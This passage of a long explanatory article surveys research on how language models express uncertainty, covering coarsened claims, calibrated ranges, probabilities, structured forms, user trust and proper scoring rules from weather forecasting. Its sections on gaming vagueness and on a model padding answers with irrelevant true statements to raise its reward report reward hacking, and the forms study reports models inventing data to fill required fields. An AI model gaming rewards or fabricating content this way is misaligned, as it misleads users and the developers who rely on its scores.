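| Keep or delete each claim | 10,823 | 98.8 per cent | 92.5 per cent | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or omit each claim | 11,085 | 98.7 per cent | 93.8 per cent | 0.913 |

The system cut unsupported claims from about 900 to about 150 and kept most of the detail, but coarsening contributed little to this. The figures imply that the system coarsened only about 260 claims, or 2 per cent, and omitted about 620. Simply deleting doubtful claims did nearly as well. The value of 0.6 for a coarser claim is also an assumption, and a reader who wanted only the exact figure might value a coarser claim at zero.

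Goren and colleagues found a larger advantage over deletion with selective abstraction, a method that offers more than one fallback. The model rates its confidence in each claim. For each doubtful claim, it writes usually four or five increasingly general versions and picks the most specific one that passes a set level of confidence. It then rewrites the surviving claims as continuous text.

To measure how much information remains, the researchers count how many things a statement could describe:

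information = 1 − log(number that fit the statement) / log(number of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. These counts give "born in London" an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" a score of 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" therefore loses less than a third of the information, while deleting the claim loses all of it.

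Across five models, selective abstraction improved a combined measure of errors and lost information by an average of 21 per cent over deletion for biographies, and 13 per cent for other topics. The largest gain was 35.6 per cent, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. These results probably differ from Huang and colleagues' partly because most of these models made many more errors, which left more claims to salvage.

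Editing an answer can work better than deletion and still leave the answer less useful than the original. Goren and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare the usefulness of 100 edited answers with that of the unedited ones. The edited answer won 58 times, lost 21 times and tied 21 times. But for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, it won only 3 times and lost 12. Many of GPT-5.2's original answers were about as accurate as the edited ones, so the edits mostly removed useful detail. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 25, but the study did not ask the people who would actually use such answers.

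### Setting the error rate in advance

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how much detail to remove. In a small test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, kept only claims that it rated at least 80 per cent likely to be true. A fact-checking program found no support in Wikipedia for 64 per cent of the remaining claims, compared with 81 per cent before. Accurate ratings would have left at most about 20 per cent of the claims false, and although Wikipedia doesn't contain every true fact, the gap is too wide to take the model's ratings literally.

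Developers can correct for this by testing the method on questions with known answers. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B. They started with the most common answer and added others in order of their closeness to it. For instance, if most answers dated Brexit to 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was more common than 2019. GPT-4o then wrote a statement to cover each successively larger set.

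The researchers used half of the questions to find how many of the 100 answers a statement had to cover to be right at a chosen rate. On the other half, the statements met that rate, both for SimpleQA and for real questions people had typed into Google. The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to any one answer, and it can weaken on new material. Goren and colleagues used a related procedure, and their cut-off points worked less well on biographies when set using other topics.

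In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what share of the facts must be correct, since someone brainstorming can tolerate more errors than someone checking a drug dose. They removed the least certain facts from biographies until the required share was correct, then trained Mistral 7B on the results. Unlike the methods above, theirs drops doubtful facts instead of replacing them with less specific ones.

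The training worked only partly. When users asked for 90 per cent of the facts to be right, 12.6 per cent of the trained model's biographies met that target, compared with 5.5 per cent of the original model's when it was given no target. Giving the original model the target lowered its figure slightly, to 3.8 per cent. When users asked for every fact to be right, 23.6 per cent of the trained model's biographies met the target, compared with none before training. Because a biography with no errors also meets the 90 per cent target, users who wanted 90 per cent accuracy would have got it more often by asking for 100 per cent.

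### When all the samples agree and are wrong

Repeated sampling can't expose an error that every answer shares, just as repeated runs could not have exposed the faulty rating curve on the Red River. All 20 of Gemma's sampled answers gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. After training, Gemma dropped the day it had given before but kept the wrong year. "The 1890s" would have been right, but nothing in the samples showed that Gemma should be less precise. A reader might even trust "1898" more than a full date, because giving only the year looks careful.

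*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors, and applies the term only when the model gives the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further samples. DRAG and Ellinger and Groh's training both let such errors through.

A more consistent model is also not necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related questions. The more consistent models were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes than others with similar test results. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be. This kind of consistency differs from repeating an answer to the same question, but the finding is another reason not to treat agreement as evidence of truth.

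Training with rewards for correct answers can also make a model's samples agree without adding knowledge. A rule that accepts an answer when 16 samples match would then accept almost everything. Testing against known answers reveals this problem if the test includes people about as obscure as those users ask about. For the engraver, a developer could test the model on other minor artists whose birth dates survive in archives but rarely appear online.

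### How vagueness can be gamed

A weak model can look reliable if its answers are vague. The untrained LFM2.5 got 14 per cent of dates right, and cutting its dates to the century raised that to 87 per cent. Its score was still only 0.03, barely better than not answering. Jiang and colleagues report that their method gave a small model higher accuracy than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. To test the method, they had to change the grading so that it no longer penalised less specific answers. But the small model was more accurate because its answers were less specific, so the comparison doesn't show that it had more knowledge.

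Some scoring rules reward replies that require no knowledge. As a check, Ellinger and Groh compared their models with fixed replies such as "was written by an author" and "was married to someone", which they counted as always true. Under a rule that ranks any true answer above a wrong answer or no answer, these replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. Even the trained Qwen lost to them 48 per cent of the time and won 33 per cent. A score based on information would give roughly zero to a reply that rules nothing out.

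Models learn to exploit these loopholes when a reward contains them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model that raised its measured accuracy and level of detail during training by adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. With one version of the reward, its answers won only 36.9 per cent of comparisons with the original model's. Combining the accuracy reward with one for relevance raised this to 54.4 per cent, and accuracy still improved by 23 points. Counting true statements would not have exposed the problem, because the padded answers contained many of them.

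Coarsening methods can produce similarly empty text without any such incentive. Goren and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b why a friend might not have replied after an argument. When they required 75 per cent confidence, the edited answer included "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion." A rewriting model trained by Jiang and colleagues first reduced a man's birthday, 8 May 1994, to the year. When they asked for more certainty, it wrote that he was born on a day "not a typical or common birthdate". This description is longer and less informative than "1994", and it may be false.

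Huang and colleagues warn that developers could use coarsening to make weak systems seem trustworthy, and they recommend reporting both how much detail remains and how much of it the evidence supports. A test should also include easy questions, because one limited to obscure engravers would not show whether an assistant is needlessly vague about well-known facts. For example, dating Einstein's birth to "the nineteenth century" is correct but scores 0.18, while the exact date would score 1.

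## Ranges, alternatives and forms as output formats

Ranges, probabilities and lists of alternatives can keep information that a coarser answer such as "the 1740s" leaves out, and weather forecasters have used most of these formats. They are harder for assistants to use, because language models are poor at judging how wide a range should be and software often makes them answer in forms with no place to express doubt.

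### One repair in five formats

Suppose a user finds a damp patch on a bedroom ceiling and asks what the roof repair will cost. In this invented example, there is a 60 per cent chance that the chimney seal has failed, which costs £400 to £900 to fix and typically about £600. There is a 30 per cent chance of broken slates, at £1,500 to £3,000 and typically £2,000, and a 10 per cent chance of rotten timbers, at £6,000 to £12,000 and typically £8,000. An assistant could answer in any of the following ways.

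| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Single figure | "It will cost £1,760." |
| Range | "There is a 90 per cent chance that it will cost between £400 and £3,000." |
| Probability | "There is a 10 per cent chance that it will cost more than £5,000." |
| Weighted alternatives | "Chimney seal, 60 per cent, about £600. Broken slates, 30 per cent, about £2,000. Rotten timbers, 10 per cent, about £8,000." |
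| Best estimate with a condition | "Probably about £600, for a new chimney seal. If a screwdriver sinks into the roof timbers, expect £6,000 to £12,000." |

The single figure is the average of the typical costs, weighted by probability. It is nearly three times the most likely bill, and a reader could mistake it for a builder's quote.

A range is convenient for budgeting, but this one leaves out the rotten timbers because the other two causes already make up 90 per cent. Extending it to £12,000 would include them, but it would also include the amounts between £3,000 and £6,000, where no bill would fall. Ranges work best when the possible answers cluster around one value.

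A probability suits someone with a specific question, such as whether £5,000 of savings will be enough for what they are planning. The assistant has to know what the user is deciding, because the probability that £5,000 will be enough is of little use to someone who has only £2,000.

The list of alternatives shows that the cost depends on which fault caused the leak. It takes longer to read, but it contains everything needed to calculate the range or the probability. The conditional answer is shorter and gives the user a way to find out more, so it is probably the best choice when a cheap test exists. It can also work for historical questions. An assistant could say that the engraver was probably born in 1743 if the parish register entry is his, and otherwise sometime in the 1740s.

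Some assistants already combine these formats without being asked. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 forecasts Montreal's 2027 population. The model gave a best estimate of 4.76 million and a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, and it explained which trend would lead to each end of the range. It didn't give the probability that the true figure would fall inside the range.

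### Repeated answers as an ensemble

An assistant can estimate a percentage by putting the same question to the model many times and counting how often each answer appears, much as the Met Office counts the runs that produce snow. If 12 out of 20 answers give the chimney seal as the cause, the estimated chance is 60 per cent.

The likeness to a weather ensemble is only partial, and not just because the randomness in a model's answers has no basis in measured errors. The answers all come from the same parameters and the same training text, so they share whatever errors that text contained. For numerical answers,

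average squared error = (spread of the answers)² + (shared error)²

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the model's estimates for a chimney seal centre on £600 with a spread of £200, but its training text is full of old prices and the true cost is now £1,000. The shared error is £400, and the typical error is about £450, more than twice what the spread suggests. Asking a thousand more times would pin down the £600 more exactly and bring it no closer to £1,000.

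In a small test on trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared each wrong answer with three more answers from the same model. All three supported the wrong answer in four of nine cases for DeepSeek and two of eight for Claude Sonnet.

Reasoning step by step before answering can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests), reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. On one set of maths problems, it rose from 38 to 51 per cent for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the overall effect on users may still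 be good, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by asking again.

Weather ensembles often have too little spread as well. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) describes this as a frequent fault of forecasting systems in daily use, and *SimCast-S2S* (2026) found it in ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the weeks ahead. Forecasters can compare the spread with the weather that follows and adjust it, but nobody will ever make that comparison for the engraver's birthday.

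Meteorologists recommend combining several models, which would remove errors specific to one of them. This may help less with language models because, as *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, different models often choose the same wrong answer.

### How often the ranges contain the truth

A simpler method is to ask the model for a range directly. The small models Epstein and colleagues tested gave ranges that were much too narrow, and newer and larger models also fall short.

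Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models 1,000 questions about figures that appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models had no training data from after August 2025 but could search an archive of earlier articles. None of the models gave ranges that contained the correct answer as often as the 90 per cent target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79 per cent, followed by Grok 4 at 76 and GPT-5.4 at 75. Most models' ranges contained more than 80 per cent of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65 per cent of answers above 100,000.

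*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from survey data and chose figures that did not appear word for word in published sources, so that the models couldn't recall them.

| Study | Questions about | Target | Ranges that contained the truth |
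|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | science competition puzzles | 99 per cent | about 65 per cent |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | figures in later news | 90 per cent | 62 to 79 per cent |
| Hobor and colleagues | population statistics | 95 per cent | 9 to 44 per cent |

The type of question seems to matter at least as much as the model. Both of the newer studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its 90 per cent ranges contained 65 to 73 per cent of the news figures, depending on how long it reasoned, while its 95 per cent ranges contained only about 43 per cent of the population statistics. A user therefore can't correct the ranges with one rule of thumb, such as doubling every range.

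Wider ranges don't help if they are in the wrong place. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true ones, yet seven of the eight did worse than ranges chosen at random. GPT-5's ranges contained the true value 15 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the random ranges.

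Stating the probability in the request improves coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for a range without saying how certain it should be, coverage fell from 75 to 68 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar drop. An answer like GPT-5.1's "plausible range" for Montreal may therefore be narrower than the range the model would give if asked for 90 per cent certainty.

Even a poor estimate can help a user who knows nothing about the quantity. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models to express their uncertainty about real quantities as probability distributions. These distributions were about as useful as five observations from the data. For the roof, that would be like seeing five neighbours' bills, which would help but wouldn't justify a figure as precise as £1,760.

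### Widening ranges with known answers

Developers can correct narrow ranges with a method called conformal prediction. It uses the model's past errors in place of its own opinion of its accuracy. The version that Epstein and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Ask the model for ranges on a set of questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the truth lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
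3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and pick the one that would cover the desired share of questions. With 500 questions and a target of 99 per cent, it is the 496th.
4. Add that distance to both ends of every new range.

The models gave their answers as powers of ten. Suppose a model estimates that covering Pennsylvania would take between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² pennies, when the true number is about 10¹³. If the correction from step 3 is 3, the range widens to between 10⁷ and 10¹⁵, or from ten million to a quadrillion pennies. The new range contains the true number, but few users would find it useful.

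The correction brought coverage close to the target. A score that penalises both misses and width fell by 54 per cent, so by that measure the better coverage outweighed the extra width. But this version widens every range by the same amount, including those for easy questions. Hobor and colleagues instead scaled the correction to the width of each original range, so the model's widest ranges grew most. Coverage came close to 95 per cent for most combinations of model and subject.

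Both versions rely on the new questions resembling the old ones and on the model staying the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested what happens when a developer makes the correction with one group of settings and runs the model with another. In one test with a 70 per cent target, coverage was almost exactly on target when the settings matched and an average of 15 to 21 points too low when they differed. A developer would have to repeat the correction after each such change.

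Epstein and colleagues also found that a model can hold more information about its uncertainty than its written ranges show. They built new ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different numbers as the start of its answer. With a target of 90 per cent, these ranges contained the truth 85 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the ranges the model wrote. With a target of 99 per cent, the new ranges contained it only 90 per cent of the time. The method needs no questions with known answers. Its main drawback is that many companies don't let outsiders see enough of these probabilities.

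### Probabilities for a fixed claim

A developer can also fix the width of the range and ask the model for the probability that the range contains the true value. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called LifeEval. The researchers gave eleven models a person's sex and current age, and asked each model to guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability, so the researchers could score each answer against it.

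For guesses within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34 per cent when the true chance was under 10 per cent. For guesses within 20 years, their stated confidence was too low, at 81 per cent when the true chance was 92 per cent. Their stated confidence changed too little as the task became harder or easier, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

The average combines two types of model with very different results. The five that reasoned before answering gave an average confidence of 53.5 per cent and would have been right 54.2 per cent of the time. The six that didn't gave an average confidence of 66.5 per cent but would have been right 52.8 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the life tables may have been in some of their training data.

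Later models can also do fairly well at attaching a probability to a single answer. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model. A human tester had the smallest gap. These gaps look much better than the shortfalls for ranges, but the studies used different questions, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for a probability works better than asking for a range. A fair test would put the same question to the same model both ways.

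### What rounding a probability loses

Research on human forecasters suggests that an assistant would usually lose information by saying "unlikely" instead of "10 per cent", even if models' probabilities are imperfect. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) examined 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in a tournament on world events that ran from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters gave percentages on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

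The researchers then made the percentages coarser to match the expressions that intelligence analysts use. The standard list of phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", divides the scale into seven steps. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and "we judge that" divides it into two, since it implies only that something is more likely than not. Coarsening the percentages consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result held for short-term and long-term forecasts and for different scoring methods, and it didn't depend on forecasters having unusual education or skill with numbers.

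Vague words can also mislead readers about whether something is more likely than not. Friedman and colleagues describe how American military chiefs privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

Rounding reduced forecasters' accuracy in Friedman and colleagues' study, which considered whether it could help by making some overconfident forecasts less extreme. Rounding might still help language models if their overconfidence is worse, but nobody has run the same test on them. Many models already round a little. In Michael and colleagues' study, 91 per cent of the probabilities from models that didn't reason first were multiples of five, compared with 61 per cent from those that did. Multiples of five still allow 21 possible values,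 far more than the seven steps of the analysts' phrases.

A coarser date is still acceptable. "The 1740s, with a 90 per cent chance" gives only a decade for the birth because the evidence is thin, but it states exactly how much to trust that decade. Making the probability deliberately vague as well would make the answer worse. LeClerc's road managers, for example, should have salted whenever the chance of ice was at least 17 per cent. "Unlikely" can mean either 5 or 30 per cent, so they could not have used it to decide whether to salt.

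### Lists that leave room for other answers

Ordinary training rewards one best answer, so it does little to prepare a model to list alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to give three answers at once, each with a confidence. The reward rose with the number of correct answers and fell when the confidences were wrong. They compared this model with one that was trained to give a single answer with a confidence and was asked each question three times.

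On a set of medical cases where several diagnoses could be acceptable, the list contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for the three separate answers, and used little more than a third as much text. However, a user who reads only the first diagnosis would do better with the other model's single answer, which was right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the first diagnosis on the list.

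A more serious fault was that the model's confidences tended to add up to 100 per cent, which left no chance that the right answer was missing from its list. In one printed example, it gave tuberculosis 40 per cent, pneumonia 30 and bronchitis 30. It still tended to do this on general questions with some of the necessary information removed, even though the right answer was among its three only 27 per cent of the time. Training did not correct the problem. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research that found the opposite error, with confidences that often added up to more than 100 per cent.

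The roof list has the same fault as the medical one. Its three causes add up to 100 per cent, although condensation can also cause damp patches. Adding "something else, 10 per cent" and reducing the other figures would fix that. In a related method, people divide the whole scale into intervals and give each one a probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* also reports that this makes them less overconfident, because they consider values they would otherwise have ignored.

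### Forms that require an answer

All these formats require the assistant to have a place to express uncertainty. Much of what models write goes to other software, usually in JSON, a text format that works like a form with named fields. A field may accept only certain values, such as "positive", "negative" or "mixed".

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what models do when a form requires information they don't have. Usman gave thirteen models social media posts with the number of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and had them describe how people had reacted. Usman varied only the answer format. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction.

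| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 per cent | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 per cent | 9 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 per cent | 58 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Nine open models | 65 to 100 per cent | 60 to 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

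GPT-5.5 declined to guess in prose and used the option when it had one, which shows it could detect that the evidence was missing. It invented an answer only when a required field lacked that option. The option also almost always worked for Opus, but it failed for Sonnet, Haiku and all nine open models, most of which also invented reactions in prose.

Haiku's zero in the last column has a drawback. Haiku refused the form in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation in prose, and Opus did the same in 39 of 53. Software that requires JSON can't parse such a reply, so an honest refusal would register as a crash. Usman calls this the refusal tax. A developer who sees only the crashes might replace Haiku with a model that always fills in the form.

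In a second test, on customer support calls without transcripts, Opus refused in a better way, by returning valid JSON of its own design with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because the form offered only a fixed set of choices for that field. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted any text, including "no quote available". When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models all filled in the form correctly.

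Telling models not to infer people's feelings reduced invention in prose from 39 to 4 per cent in an earlier version of the test. When the output had required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, though there were only ten trials for each.

Usman is a single independent researcher, and the inputs were artificial. With 40 trials per result, an observed rate of 100 per cent could mean a true rate as low as 91 per cent. The contrast for GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance, but the exact rates may not hold for other forms. The same model could also behave differently on the two tests. Sonnet, for example, invented the reactions of a crowd 90 per cent of the time but never invented anything about a customer.

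A museum's database could cause the same problem with the engraver. If it requires a birth date with a day, month and year, the assistant must either invent a date or submit an invalid entry. Fields for the earliest and latest possible year, the probability that the range is right and a reason for any blank would let the assistant record "1740 to 1749, 90 per cent". Usman's cases had either no evidence or enough to fill in the form, so it is unclear how well models would use such fields when the evidence is partial.

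### How users respond to stated doubt

Users may take little notice when an assistant expresses doubt. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine doses. Some answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. Others listed sources or had no sign at all.

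Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked with low confidence at 3.62. The difference was statistically significant but small, and participants still considered the low-confidence answers fairly accurate. Their ratings also differed little between correct answers (3.78) and incorrect ones (3.63). Once they learned whether an answer was correct, the type of confidence marking no longer affected their trust.

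The experiment measured opinions about one screenshot, and participants had nothing to gain or lose. In the road-salting games, where participants had something at stake, those who saw probabilities made better decisions. The wording may also matter. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected how much people trusted and relied on the answers, but the effects were very sensitive to the phrasing.

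Trust fell further when a confident answer turned out to be wrong than when an uncertain one did. Ulmer and colleagues review earlier studies of human speakers, which likewise found that trust built by hedged statements better survived later errors.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what "85 per cent confident" meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought that 85 per cent of the answer was right, or that it matched its source to that extent, and one believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A percentage attached to a whole answer is easy to misread in these ways, whereas "There is a 10 per cent chance that the timbers are rotten" at least makes clear what the number refers to. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more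 exact, yet in the experiment percentages earned the least initial trust of any sign.

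## Rewards that make unsupported detail costly

An assistant that can express doubt still needs training that rewards honest doubt. Weather forecasters faced a similar problem when they began grading their own forecasts, and researchers now use the scores those forecasters devised as rewards for training language models.

### How forecasters learned to score doubt

Counting right answers can make poor forecasts look excellent. In 1884 Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of experimental tornado forecasts, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy later examined. More than 95 per cent of the forecasts were right, but tornadoes are so rare that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right even more often.

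Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems led forecasters into "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. Brier's solution was to have forecasters state a probability and to penalise the squared gap between it and what happened:

penalty = (q − o)²

Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is now known as the Brier score, and lower is better. Brier's own version added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figure. It gives these results for ten occasions, three of them wet. (Brier calculated the first three scores, and the fourth follows from the same formula.)

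| Forecasts | Score |
|---|---|
| The forecaster's actual probabilities | 0.19 |
| 30 per cent every time | 0.42 |
| 20 per cent every time | 0.44 |
| Certain of no rain every time | 0.60 |

Someone who always predicted a dry day would be right seven times in ten, yet gets the worst score here.

The Brier score rewards honesty, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects an average penalty of

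p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If a model assigns a 10 per cent chance to "14 March 1743" being the engraver's birthday, its expected penalty is 0.09 if it reports that probability and 0.73 if it claims 90 per cent. The second term, p(1 − p), shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the model can still lower its expected penalty by learning more about the question.

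Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome is essential. With the plain gap, a forecaster who believed there was a 60 per cent chance of rain and stated a probability of q would expect a penalty of 0.6 − 0.2q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the best strategy would be to claim certainty.

The US Weather Bureau tried Brier's score for several months on forecasts of rain in six-hour periods. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80 per cent or more. Some forecasters criticised the score. Brier attributed this partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disillusionment at how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

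### What makes a forecast good

A score measures only part of what people want from a forecast. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment), quality (it matches the weather) and value (it benefits the people who use it). Murphy called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" (quoted in Brown, *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*). By that standard, "14 March 1743" is a bad answer from a model that names a different day each time it is asked, even if the date is right.

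A better forecast is not always more useful. A road manager who should salt whenever the chance of ice exceeds 17 per cent gains nothing from a better forecast that raises the estimate from 40 to 60 per cent, because the decision stays the same.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasts should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but can't tell anyone which days will be wet. Predicting that a river will crest at exactly 49 feet is as sharp as possible, but the prediction will usually be wrong.

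### A score for ranges

The interval score combines both requirements in one number. For a range that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, it is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

Lower scores are better. For a 90 per cent range, α is 0.1, so each foot of a miss adds 20 points and each foot of width adds one. The table shows scores for the 1997 Red River flood, with the crest rounded to 54 feet. The last column gives the average score over many floods if crests follow a bell curve around 49 feet and typically differ from that by 5 feet, roughly the size of past errors at East Grand Forks.

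| Forecast in feet | Crest of 54 | Crest of 49 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 48 to 50 | 82 | 2 | 83 |
| 40 to 58 | 18 | 18 | 26 |
| 20 to 78 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

You can't tell from one flood who forecasts best. If the river had stopped at 49 feet, the single figure would have scored zero, the best possible score. The same forecast in 1979 had been almost exactly right. Over many floods, the range of 40 to 58 feet scores best by a wide margin. The range of 20 to 78 would almost never miss, but the penalty for its width is larger than the penalties it avoids.

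Forecasters can expect their best score when they give the range they believe has a 90 per cent chance of containing the river's level. Raising the upper end by a foot loses one point but avoids losing 20 whenever the river goes above it, so it improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same applies at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 5 per cent chance outside each end. Yaniv and Foster's formula for which estimates people like gives its best ratings to ranges that contain the truth only about 41 per cent of the time.

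Checking coverage and average width separately isn't enough. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated 100,000 forecasts by several methods, two of which produced ranges that contained the truth 95 per cent of the time. One had a slightly smaller average width than the other, 3.79 against 4.00, but a worse interval score, 10.64 against 9.55. Its average width was smaller because it shrank its range to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. A developer who looked only at coverage and average width would have chosen this method, even though it gave false precision where that did the most harm.

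### Scoring a whole ensemble

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the same idea from ranges to whole distributions. It adds up the Brier penalties for every possible threshold: the chance of no more than one inch of snow, no more than two inches, and so on. For an ensemble, this works out as

CRPS = average distance from the runs to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two runs

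Lower scores are again better. With only one run, the second term disappears and the score is the size of the error, so forecasters can compare single runs and ensembles directly.

In the town for which half the runs predict 16 inches of snow and half predict none, the runs are off by 8 inches on average, whichever happens. Two runs picked at random also differ by 8 inches on average. The CRPS is the average error minus half that average difference, or 8 − 4 = 4. A single forecast of 8 inches scores 8.

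If a storm is equally likely to bring 16 inches or none, squared error favors a forecast of 8 inches. That forecast gets a penalty of 64 either way, while a forecast of 16 or 0 gets no penalty half the time and 256 the other half, an average of 128. A weather model trained to produce one map with the smallest squared error therefore learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average is very unlikely to occur. If a storm could take either of two tracks, the map shows a weak patch covering both. A model that produces several forecasts and is trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does better by keeping the two outcomes separate and predicting each in the right share of its forecasts.

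Mylne expects training on the CRPS to produce good probabilities, but asks whether AI ensembles trained this way can also produce scenarios that make meteorological sense, and how they will handle extremes. If the score is calculated separately for each place, it doesn't penalise a run that combines rain in one town with incompatible weather in the next. Similarly, a language model writing a biography could give sensible odds for each date but pair a birth in 1749 with an apprenticeship in 1752.

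### Plausible scores that reward false certainty

Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from a five-run ensemble with a typical error of 3.30 millibars but a typical spread of only 2.13, so the spread needed to be about one and a half times as large. The researchers multiplied the spread by various factors to find which factor did best on each score.

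| Score | Best multiple of the spread |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.62 |
| Logarithm of the forecast curve's height at the outcome | 2.41 |
| Height of the forecast curve at the outcome | 0.05 |
| Probability of landing within 1 millibar of the outcome | 0.02 |

The first two scores are proper, and both reward more spread. The logarithmic score rewards the largest increase because it heavily penalizes a forecaster when an outcome they considered very unlikely occurs. The other two reward cutting a spread that was already too small to a twentieth or a fiftieth of its size, even though they seem reasonable because they reward giving a high probability to what happened. Like the unsquared gap, they reward putting all the probability on the most likely value.

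Another improper score in the same work adds separate penalties for the squared error and the stated spread, so the best response is to give the average and state no spread. A labeller who marks an answer down for errors, and separately for sounding unsure, uses much the same rule.

### Tests with a stated threshold

Most tests of language models ask for answers, not probabilities. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

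p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

The researchers want a model to give the most useful answer that it is at least that confident in. The right level of detail for the engraver's birth date would change with the threshold as follows.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Most specific answer worth giving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 March 1743 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1743 |
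| 0.75 | 3 | the 1740s |
| 0.95 | 19 | the eighteenth century |

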